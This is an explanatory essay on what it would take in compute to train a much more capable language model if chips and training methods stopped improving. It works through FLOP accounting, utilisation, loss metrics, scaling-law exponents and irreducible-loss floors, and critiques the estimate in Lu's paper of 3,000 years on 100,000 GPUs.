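# How much computing power advanced AI would need if hardware and algorithms stopped improving

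## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Researchers who study the growth of AI sometimes ask how much computing power a more capable model would need if chips and training methods stopped improving. The best-known answer, from Lu's *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), is about 3,000 years of training on 100,000 GPUs, or about 300 million GPUs for one year. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train most large AI models. Lu uses these figures to measure how much AI progress depends on continual improvement, and does not propose that anyone attempt either project.

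A forecaster needs such a measure because several kinds of progress are happening at once, and a trend line alone cannot separate them. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It attributes that growth to more chips running in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Better training methods add further gains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the effects of better hardware, higher spending on hardware and better algorithms to get a combined growth rate of about 10× a year.

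One of these sources of growth can stop while others continue. A company can keep buying chips for as long as it has money and electricity, even if nobody designs better ones. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale, but cheaper computing had helped make that scale affordable. Assuming that hardware and algorithms stop improving is a crude way to estimate how much more computing power companies would have to buy to make up for the lost improvements.

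### Counting the compute

Training a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. An accelerator is a chip designed for this arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Four quantities give the total:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

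Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend this method to regulators, partly for its simplicity, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, close to $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that peak that training achieves, and they give its usual range as 20% to 60%. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. For the H100, 40% is a reasonable round figure, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1.

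An accelerator-year is one accelerator running for one year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so an H100 at 40% utilisation performs about $1.25 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in that time. This figure can be checked against the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lu puts its training at 30.8 million GPU-hours, or about 3,500 accelerator-years, which is equivalent to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Erben and colleagues also calculate the total from the model's size, counting six operations per parameter for each piece of training text, and get $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The two estimates differ by about a sixth, which hardly matters when the question concerns factors of thousands.

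Because the calculation multiplies the number of chips by the years they run, chips and years are interchangeable in theory. Lu's two answers, 100,000 chips for 3,000 years and 300 million chips for one year, both equal 300 million accelerator-years.

Comparing chips of different generations by peak speed can mislead, though. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second for its version of Nvidia's newer B300, so each counts as roughly 2.25 H100-equivalents. But the main training phase of the Beam model ran at 21% utilisation in steady state, and averaged 18% when warm-up after restarts is included. At 18%, each B300 delivered 405 trillion FLOP per second, almost exactly what an H100 delivers at 40%. A projection that counts chips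 without giving their utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Measuring a model by its loss

The projection also needs a measure of how good a model is, and Lu uses loss, which is lower for better models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, its loss is 0.69 nats. A probability of 9/10 gives 0.11 nats, and 1/20 gives 3.00. The average over these three tokens is 1.27 nats per token, and a model's overall loss is the same kind of average over a large body of text.

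A natural reference point for poor performance is a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Its loss is $\ln V$ (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026), or 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Loss measures how much probability a model gives to the right token, not how often its top guess is right. Lu loosely describes the target behind the headline figures, 0.68 nats, as about 50% prediction accuracy. But a model that always gave the right token a probability of just over 1/2 would have a loss of about 0.69, and its top guess would always be right. Another model could have the same average loss by being nearly certain of the right token in most cases and badly wrong in a few. Two models' losses are also comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

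### Scaling laws and the floor beneath them

A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, for how loss falls as compute, model size or data grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that, when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

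$$L \propto C^{-\kappa}$$

Here $L$ is loss, $C$ is training compute and $\kappa$ is the scaling exponent, estimated at about 0.050. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With this exponent, doubling compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times. Lu's answer runs to millennia because this exponent is so small.

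A scaling law may not hold outside the range of the runs it was fitted to. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents such a law as a local empirical model, not a theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. A projection to thousands of times today's compute has to assume that the slope stays the same over that whole range.

The simple power law also cannot hold forever. It implies that enough compute would bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve must flatten before then. Text is not fully predictable. After the words "she was born in", a perfect reader of everything ever written would still not know which town comes next. The loss that remains in a fitted law however much compute goes in is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal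 Large Language Models*, drew on more than 400 training runs to fit a formula that includes it:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so the second and third terms shrink as the model and its data grow, while $E$ stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text itself is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies $E$ with the loss of the best possible predictor. Researchers don't observe $E$ directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends.

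When a developer balances model size and data well, the formula reduces to $L = E + KC^{-\kappa}$, which depends only on compute, $C$, with $K$ a constant. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses this form, in which the power law applies only to the excess loss above the floor, $L - E$. The 2025 headline figures use the version without a floor.

The compute estimate can depend heavily on the assumed floor, the level below which more compute cannot reduce the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0, the target is 0.75, and doubling today's compute would cut the loss by about 3.4%. If there is no floor, reaching the target takes about 315 times the compute. If the floor is 0.5, the loss above the floor has to halve, from 0.5 to 0.25, which takes about 1,000 times the compute. If the floor is 0.75 or higher, no amount of compute is enough. Runs near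 the present scale would have similar losses in all three cases.

### Better chips and better methods

The question holds both hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency fixed. Hardware efficiency is the number of operations obtained per chip, per dollar or per joule, and these three measures can change at different rates. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most new spending. A training run of a given size costs less on a Blackwell chip than on an older one, though it needs the same number of FLOP.

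Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance. The standard example of an improvement is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Researchers call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. Better training data can have the same effect as a better algorithm, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the gains people usually credit to algorithms.

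Because the ratio grows with scale, a developer who kept today's transformer unchanged and trained it with more compute would keep pulling further ahead of the LSTM. Measured against the LSTM, this would look like algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything. The no-improvement assumption holds both hardware and algorithmic efficiency at today's level, so it has to fix the methods themselves rather than a measured gain over an older method. The number of chips and the length of the training run can still grow.

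### Conditional projections and forecasts

A projection under this assumption estimates how much compute a target would take if nothing improved. Lu states that the 3,000-fold increase in compute does not translate into a realistic timetable, and uses the figure to argue that efficiency has to keep rising. Chips have improved since the paper appeared, but this does not refute the figure, which assumes no improvement. A wrong exponent, a neglected floor, or evidence that the power law bends beyond the range of past experiments would refute it.

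A forecast is a claim about what will actually happen, so it can be checked when its date arrives. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests of ability on a single scale, found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, and extended that trend to October 2028. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for that date, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The trend combines the effects of more chips, better chips and better methods without separating them, and they acknowledge that a change in those drivers could slow it.

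*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a forecast of compute with the explicit condition that AI does not set off a runaway acceleration of AI research through software alone. In its model, new algorithms come from experiments, which use compute. If compute grows half as fast in this model, so does the time horizon.

If that model is even roughly right, a world with vastly more compute and no new methods is unlikely ever to exist, because anyone who owned 300 million GPUs would presumably use some of them to search for better algorithms and would probably find a few. The calculation is still a valid way to isolate what additional compute can do, but it would be a mistake to treat its result as a possible future, even a pessimistic one.

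Making such a projection takes six steps:

1. Fix a baseline: a training run, real or hypothetical, with a stated compute and performance, along with a list of what stays constant.
2. Choose a target, either a loss or something the model should be able to do.
3. Convert the target into a compute multiple, which is the compute the target needs divided by the compute of the baseline run. With exponents as small as 0.05, slight errors in the inputs become very large here.
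4. Divide the required compute between the number of accelerators and the length of training.
5. Compare the result with the money, electricity, chips and data that anyone could realistically supply.
6. Let efficiency improve again, and see how far the answer falls.

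## Choosing the baseline and deciding what is held fixed

A projection of this kind starts from one training run and a list of things held fixed. Lu starts from a hypothetical run in which a model about ten times the size of Llama 3 trains for a year on 100,000 GPUs and is assumed to reach a loss of 1.0. Lu gets the 100,000 by multiplying Llama 3's 16,000 GPUs by ten and rounding down. But Llama 3's GPU-hours equal only about 80 days on those 16,000 chips, so a full year on 100,000 is about 28 times Llama 3's GPU time, not ten.

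Lu uses a single efficiency term to cover new chips, low-precision arithmetic, better model designs and faster software, and the no-improvement assumption holds the whole term fixed. Taken literally, this means that a company with outdated training methods could not even copy a rival's published ones. A milder version of the assumption stops new inventions but lets everyone adopt existing ones. A comparison of Llama 3 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 suggests that the two versions can differ by a factor of ten or more.

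### Chips, dollars and joules

Efficiency per chip and efficiency per dollar can improve by very different amounts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, the P100, with the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, or about 100 times as much per chip. A forecaster who held efficiency per chip fixed at its 2016 level would have overestimated the number of chips a 2022 project needed by a factor of about 100, while one who held efficiency per dollar fixed would have overestimated the hardware bill by a factor of 17.

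Epoch AI finds that the power needed per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so over the long run it has hardly mattered whether a forecaster fixes dollars or joules. But energy efficiency at any one time varies between data centres. By Epoch AI's figures, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis draws about 845 watts for computing per H100-equivalent, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs Anthropic's models, draws about 1,270, or about 50% more.

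Another problem with fixing efficiency per dollar is that prices depend on more than engineering. If Nvidia halved its prices, computation per dollar would double without any chip getting better. Without new designs, competitors might eventually catch up and push prices down, or a buyer who wanted 300 million GPUs might push them up. It seems cleaner to freeze chip designs, which fixes operations per chip and per joule, and to forecast prices separately.

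Lu defines efficiency as operations per unit of time and power, which is the same as operations per joule, and also holds average power constant. With power constant, the number of chips cannot grow, which gives the answer of 3,000 years. The one-year answer also assumes no improvement, but it lets power grow and uses 3,000 times as many chips.

Most forecasters will want to let spending and chip numbers grow, but recent growth figures include the effects of both more chips and better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. If chip designs had been frozen, computing power shipped would have grown by about 65%.

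### Which methods count as today's

Deciding what to freeze is harder for methods than for chips. In 2026 Lu expressed efficiency per joule as the product of four factors: the silicon, the number format, the model architecture, and the systems that keep the chips busy. Lu calls the split heuristic because the factors interact. For example, a number format works only if the chip supports it and the training method tolerates it.

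Utilisation belongs to the last factor. Raising it from 20% to 40% doubles the useful work of every chip without a new chip or a new training algorithm, so a strict freeze has to include it. This choice has a limited effect, since a run already at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5. Even 40% may be optimistic for a fleet thousands of times larger, because chips in bigger clusters tend to spend more time exchanging data, and keeping utilisation at that level would require new engineering.

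The number format also matters, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. If the baseline run used 16 bits, the forecaster has to decide whether switching to 8 bits counts as an improvement, even though the chip already supports it. Lu counts it as one. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, conservatively used 16-bit speeds for new data centres too, to match the conditions under which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Future gains from smaller formats look small, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

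A forecaster can hold fixed either the methods of preparing data or the quality of the data. If developers kept today's filters but wanted far more text, the average quality would fall, because they would presumably have used the best text first. Forecasters usually extrapolate from a scaling law fitted to past runs, which means they assume the additional text would be as useful as the old. Today's methods might not supply enough text of that quality.

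A compute figure used as a baseline may leave out reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training on text in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Tallies of models can hide this stage. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That is sensible for counting models, but anyone who borrows a compute figure should check whether it includes the later training.

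Reinforcement learning is best left out when the target is a loss, because it trains the model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict the next token of ordinary text. But if the target is an ability, leaving it out could badly distort the answer. Lu considers only the initial training because the power law is best established there, and suggests that similar laws may hold for reinforcement learning and for the compute used when answering. Researchers haven't agreed on a formula for either.

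Compute at answering time is the compute a finished model uses to work on a question. A model can often do better by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first, and customers can already buy more of this reasoning with no change in method. It makes sense to treat this as extra spending, which the no-improvement assumption allows. A projection that converts an ability into training compute alone will then overstate what the ability requires, because part of the gain could come from longer reasoning.

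Answering questions also places different demands on a chip than training does, so hardware can still improve even if its arithmetic speed is held fixed. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Tracking only operations per second would have understated the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

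### The baseline in late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI puts at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above $10^{26}$ FLOP, in February 2025. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, and larger runs have very probably taken place since, but developers seldom publish their compute. If the largest runs kept growing at the 5× a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the record in late 2026 would be between $4 \times 10^{27}$ and $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Because that range is an extrapolation, a careful projection would give results for both it and the Grok 4 estimate.

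Data centres are easier to observe, since satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, with computing power equal to 1.475 million H100s, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million and New Carlisle with 818,000. When Lu wrote, around the start of 2025, the largest site was the first Colossus, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's records. Lu's 100,000 GPUs therefore matched the largest data centre at the time, but are about a fifteenth of the largest today.

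Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The 20 million was triple the stock of a year earlier, so 2025 added about 13 million. If the computing power of each quarter's sales keeps growing about 2.5× a year, 2026 would add about 33 million and bring the total to a little over 50 million. The 2026 figures are again an extrapolation, and most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two.

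No developer could put all of those chips into one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 at between about 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Developers use such totals for research and serving users as well as for training.

At $1.25 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for each H100 running for a year, Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 40,000 accelerator-years. Multiplying the same figure by the number of chips gives a year's output for each fleet:

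| Fleet | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's starting cluster | 100,000 | $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.475 million | $1.8 \times 10^{28}$ |
| World sales to the end of 2025 | 20 million | $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ |
| World sales to the end of 2026, extrapolated | 50 million | $6 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Lu's one-year answer | 300 million | $3.75 \times 10^{30}$ |

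At this rate Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. A run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ would take about 100 days, so the extrapolated record is at least physically possible.

The H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the accelerator-year here uses the 16-bit speed. For most chips the ratio to an H100 is about the same in both formats, so the counts can be used here, but the FLOP figures cannot be used without conversion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's peak speed at $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ 8-bit operations per second in August 2026, when it had 1.112 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that speed gives twice as many annual FLOP per H100-equivalent as the 16-bit speed does.

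Epoch AI says conversions to H100-equivalents are approximate but most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck and memory speed matters less.

Moving the baseline to late 2026 cuts the time needed to reach Lu's target from 3,000 years to about 200, which is how long Colossus 2 would take to supply the required 300 million accelerator-years. But if the forecaster also updates the starting model to one that has already trained for a year on Colossus 2, and again asks for a loss 32% lower, the answer returns to 3,000 years, though the resulting model would be better. This is because, under a pure power law, the same percentage cut in loss always needs the same multiple of compute.

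### Logical compute

These figures are meant to count operations that chips really perform. Lu counts what the 2025 paper calls logical compute, which treats every model as dense and full-precision:

$$C_{\text{logical}} = 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so for Llama 3 logical compute equals the ordinary estimate of training compute. The two differ for a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is split into smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

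Lu divides each model's logical compute by its GPU-hours and reports that DeepSeek-V3 was 17 times as efficient as Llama 3 405B. The calculation contains two mistakes that nearly cancel. First, Lu enters too few training tokens for Llama 3 (2.0 trillion), which makes its logical compute $4.86 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a twelfth of DeepSeek-V3's $5.96 \times 10^{25}$. Second, the paper prints both numbers with the same power of ten, which makes Llama 3's compute ten times too large relative to DeepSeek-V3's. Without the second mistake, Lu's inputs would give a 170-fold gap.

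But the 2.0 trillion figure is also wrong. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the number implied by the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Erben and colleagues calculated for it. The table below keeps Lu's GPU-hours, 2.224 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Llama 3, and changes only the method of counting compute.

| Way of counting | DeepSeek-V3, FLOP | Llama 3 405B, FLOP | DeepSeek's advantage per GPU-hour |
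|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's stated inputs, all parameters | $5.96 \times 10^{25}$ | $4.86 \times 10^{24}$ | 170-fold |
| 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3, all parameters | $5.96 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.79 \times 10^{25}$ | 22-fold |
| 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3, active parameters only | $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.79 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.2-fold |

Even the 1.2-fold gap is doubtful. DeepSeek used 2.78 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Lu cuts those hours by a fifth to convert them to H100 hours. The H800 has slower links between chips, but its peak 16-bit speed is the same as the H100's. Without the cut, the 22-fold gap falls to 17-fold and the 1.2-fold gap to 0.96, meaning DeepSeek's chips did slightly less arithmetic per hour than Meta's.

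So the same two training runs show either a huge gain in efficiency or none, depending on whether compute includes the idle experts. If it does, the computation avoided by leaving them idle counts as greater efficiency, and otherwise it counts as a smaller training run. The two measures differ by a factor of about 18, the ratio of 671 billion total parameters to 37 billion active ones.

Comparing the GPU time each developer needed for a given quality of model avoids the definition altogether. Lu judges the two models broadly similar at large scale, with DeepSeek-V3 ahead on several benchmarks. DeepSeek used between an eleventh and a fourteenth of Meta's GPU time, depending on how one converts the H800 hours. This is the figure that matters for a projection in chips and years. A forecaster who starts from Llama 3 and permits existing methods might therefore cut the answer more than tenfold.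 Some of the saving may come from differences in data or other details of training rather than from the mixture-of-experts design.

Lu argues against counting only the active parameters when measuring compute, because the idle experts still give the model capacity that it can use on other tokens. Leaving them out would make an efficient design look like a smaller model. The 2026 paper adds a better argument. Engineers usually try to match the loss that a dense model would have reached while using less power or money, and Lu calls that dense model a "counterfactual anchor". If every saving also changed the definition of compute, nobody could tell whether a model was more efficient or its compute was just being counted differently.

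The argument holds only if the sparse model performs as well as its dense counterpart. Lu doesn't show this for DeepSeek-V3, and a direct test would require training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, a larger run than Llama 3's. The measure is also easy to inflate. If a developer doubled the number of experts without changing how many the router selects for each token, logical compute would nearly double while the arithmetic barely changed. Measured efficiency could then nearly double even if the model hardly improved.

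When projecting how many accelerators and years are needed, it is safer to count the operations the chips perform and to specify the kind of model. Lu's headline figures are mostly unaffected by this problem, even though the hypothetical starting model is a mixture of 16 experts, because they only multiply the starting run by 3,000. The idle experts cancel out as long as the larger model leaves the same share of its parameters idle.

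## From a target loss to years and accelerators

Lu's headline figures come from a short calculation. Lu assumes that loss follows the simple power law, with no floor, and that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs keeps running at the same speed. After the cluster's first year the loss is $L_0$. After $t$ more years the cluster has done $1 + t$ times as much work, so the loss is

$$L(t) = L_0\left(1 + \frac{t}{1\text{ year}}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

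Lu gets this from a more general equation in which efficiency doubles $\gamma$ times a year. Total compute then grows as $1 + (2^{\gamma t} - 1)/(\gamma \ln 2)$, where $t$ is in years. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, this becomes $1 + t$.

If $R$ is the target loss divided by the starting loss, then

$$\text{compute multiple} = R^{-1/\kappa}$$

Lu uses an exponent $\kappa$ of 0.048, a starting loss of 1.0 nats and a target of 0.68 nats, so $R$ is also 0.68. Raising 0.68 to the power $-1/\kappa$, or about −20.8, gives about 3,090, which Lu rounds to 3,000 years on the original 100,000 GPUs. To finish within one year, a developer would need about 309 million GPUs. On H100s at 40% utilisation, either plan would take about $3.9 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, nearly 8,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

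Training the starting model for 3,000 years would not produce this result. The power law describes runs in which the developer chose the best model size for the compute available, and a model of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so 3,090 times the compute would call for about 56 times as many parameters and 56 times as much text. The earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues would give about 350 times the parameters and only 9 times the text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of this disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of their count. Those parameters make up a large share of a small model, and most of the models in the Kaplan study were small.

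### How the target and the exponent change the answer

With the exponent held at 0.048, different targets need these compute multiples:

| Target loss as a share of starting loss | Compute multiple | GPUs needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 900,000 |
| 0.8 | 104 | 10 million |
| 0.7 | 1,700 | 170 million |
| 0.68 | 3,090 | 309 million |
| 0.6 | 42,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.9 million | 190 billion |

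A target 1% lower always needs 23% more compute. A 20% cut in loss would take about half of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, running for a year, while a 40% cut would take about 200 times that entire stock for the same period. Whether the project looks enormous or absurd therefore depends on the choice of target, which Lu doesn't defend in any detail.

About a third of the 3,000 years comes from rounding the target loss to 0.68 nats. A probability of exactly 50% gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and reaching that would take about 2,070 times the compute.

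The exponent matters about as much. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, collected exponents from ten earlier studies and added their own, from models of up to 2.6 billion parameters that they trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Nearly all the exponents for laws without a floor are close to 0.05. Here is what some of them imply for Lu's target:

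| Exponent $\kappa$ | Where it comes from | Compute multiple for a 32% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | a value just below the published range | 15,000 |
| 0.043 | Ferbach and colleagues, leaving out some of the compute | 7,900 |
| 0.048 | OpenAI's GPT-3, and Lu's 2025 figures | 3,090 |
| 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues | 2,200 |
| 0.056 | a study of a better way to set up a model before training | 980 |
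| 0.063 | Lu's 2026 paper, which applies it to excess loss | 460 |
| 0.067 | GPT-4, read from a graph | 320 |

Some of this spread comes only from how researchers count operations. Ferbach and colleagues get 0.043 when they leave out the operations that belong to the model's vocabulary, and 0.048 from the same runs when they include them. This difference changes the answer from 7,900 years to about 3,090.

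Lu argues that better engineering shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, so the exponent stays the same. A comparison by Ferbach and colleagues of five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, supports this. The best optimiser saved up to 40% of the compute, yet the slopes at large scale were almost identical. But the study of model set-up found an exponent of 0.051 for the standard method and 0.056 for the new one, a difference that would cut Lu's multiple roughly in half. The widening gap between the transformer and the older LSTM also implies that a change of architecture can change the slope. If methods stop improving, their exponent should stay fixed too. Forecasters still need to know the exponent for current methods, though, and most published exponents come from older or much smaller models.

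### Where the 1.0 and the 0.68 come from

A loss of 0.68 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right tokens is $e^{-0.68}$, or about 51%. At the starting loss of 1.0 nats, it is 37%. At a loss of 0.68, a model's top guess could be right anywhere from about 2% to 100% of the time.

Lu assumes the starting loss of 1.0 and does not derive it from a fitted law. It can be checked against two fitted laws that give absolute values, both of which Ferbach and colleagues reproduce. The law of Kaplan and colleagues is

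$$L = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

and OpenAI's law for GPT-3 is

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

In both laws, $C$ is in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Lu's starting cluster performs about $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in its first year, for which both laws give a loss of about 1.17 nats. Because the exponents are so small, even a small further reduction in loss takes much more compute. Under the GPT-3 law, reaching 1.0 takes $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or 24 times what Lu's cluster performs in its first year. Reaching 0.68 takes $9 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s 74,000 years.

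Taking the starting loss from the same law that supplies Lu's exponent makes the answer 24 times as large. This doesn't seriously weaken Lu's argument, which requires only a very large number. But it is a good reason to quote 3,000 years only as the time needed to cut loss by 32%, not as the time needed to reach 0.68 nats on any actual body of text.

### The floor

None of these figures allows for the irreducible loss, or floor, in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Researchers call that formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained. For $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, its fitted constants give

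$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

The floor of 1.69 nats is far above Lu's target of 0.68 nats, so under this law no amount of compute would reach the target. Lu's starting model, with a loss of 1.0, would also be impossible.

A later correction raised the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published graph, by reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the same formula again:

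$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The new estimate of the floor has a reported standard error of 0.03 nats. The original team confirmed that their fit was wrong because the software searching for the best constants stopped too early.

These floors don't settle whether Lu's target is possible, because each floor applies to a particular body of text and a particular tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and Lu specifies neither. Suppose a model's total loss on a paragraph is 150 nats. If the tokeniser splits the paragraph into 100 tokens, the loss is 1.5 nats per token. If it makes 150 shorter tokens, the loss is 1.0 nats per token, though the model's predictions are equally good. If the tokens used by Hoffmann and colleagues were about 40% as long, their floor of 1.69 would fall to about 0.68.

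The kind of text matters too, since computer code is more predictable than most prose. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own internal code. Ferbach and colleagues read the points off OpenAI's graph, fitted a law to them and found a floor of 0.92 bits per word. That is about 0.64 nats, slightly below Lu's target, but a loss per word is not directly comparable with a loss per token.

Expressing the target as a percentage cut in loss avoids most of the tokeniser problem. Shorter tokens reduce the starting loss, the target and the floor by the same factor, so a 32% cut is still 32%. We can therefore take several fitted laws, calculate the loss each gives for Lu's first year of compute, and ask how much further that loss could fall.

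Two of the laws in this comparison come from Ferbach and colleagues, who fitted the results of their FineWeb runs in two ways. One fit used a single power law above a floor and put the floor at 1.05 nats. The other added a second power-law term, so that the loss falls steeply at first and more slowly later, and put the floor at 0.11 nats. The fit with two terms is better, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in loss, compared with 99.7%.

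| Law | Floor, nats | Loss after $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | Largest further cut possible | Compute multiple for a 32% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 1.16 | no limit | 3,090 |
| FineWeb, two slopes | 0.11 | 1.60 | 93% | a million or more |
| FineWeb, one slope | 1.05 | 1.55 | about 33% | astronomically large |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.76 | 4% | impossible |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.86 | 2% | impossible |

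Every scaling law that includes a minimum possible loss gives a much more pessimistic answer than Lu's. Under both versions of the Chinchilla law, a model trained for a year on Lu's cluster would already be within 0.07 nats of that minimum.

These results are extrapolations, some of them extreme. The largest run behind the Chinchilla law used about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so applying the law to Lu's cluster means extrapolating by a factor of about 400,000. The FineWeb laws must be extrapolated even further. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) warns that at sufficiently large budgets the Chinchilla formula flattens out at its floor, making extrapolation pointless. The GPT-3 law is based on runs of up to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so applying it to Lu's first year means extrapolating by a factor of only about 4,000.

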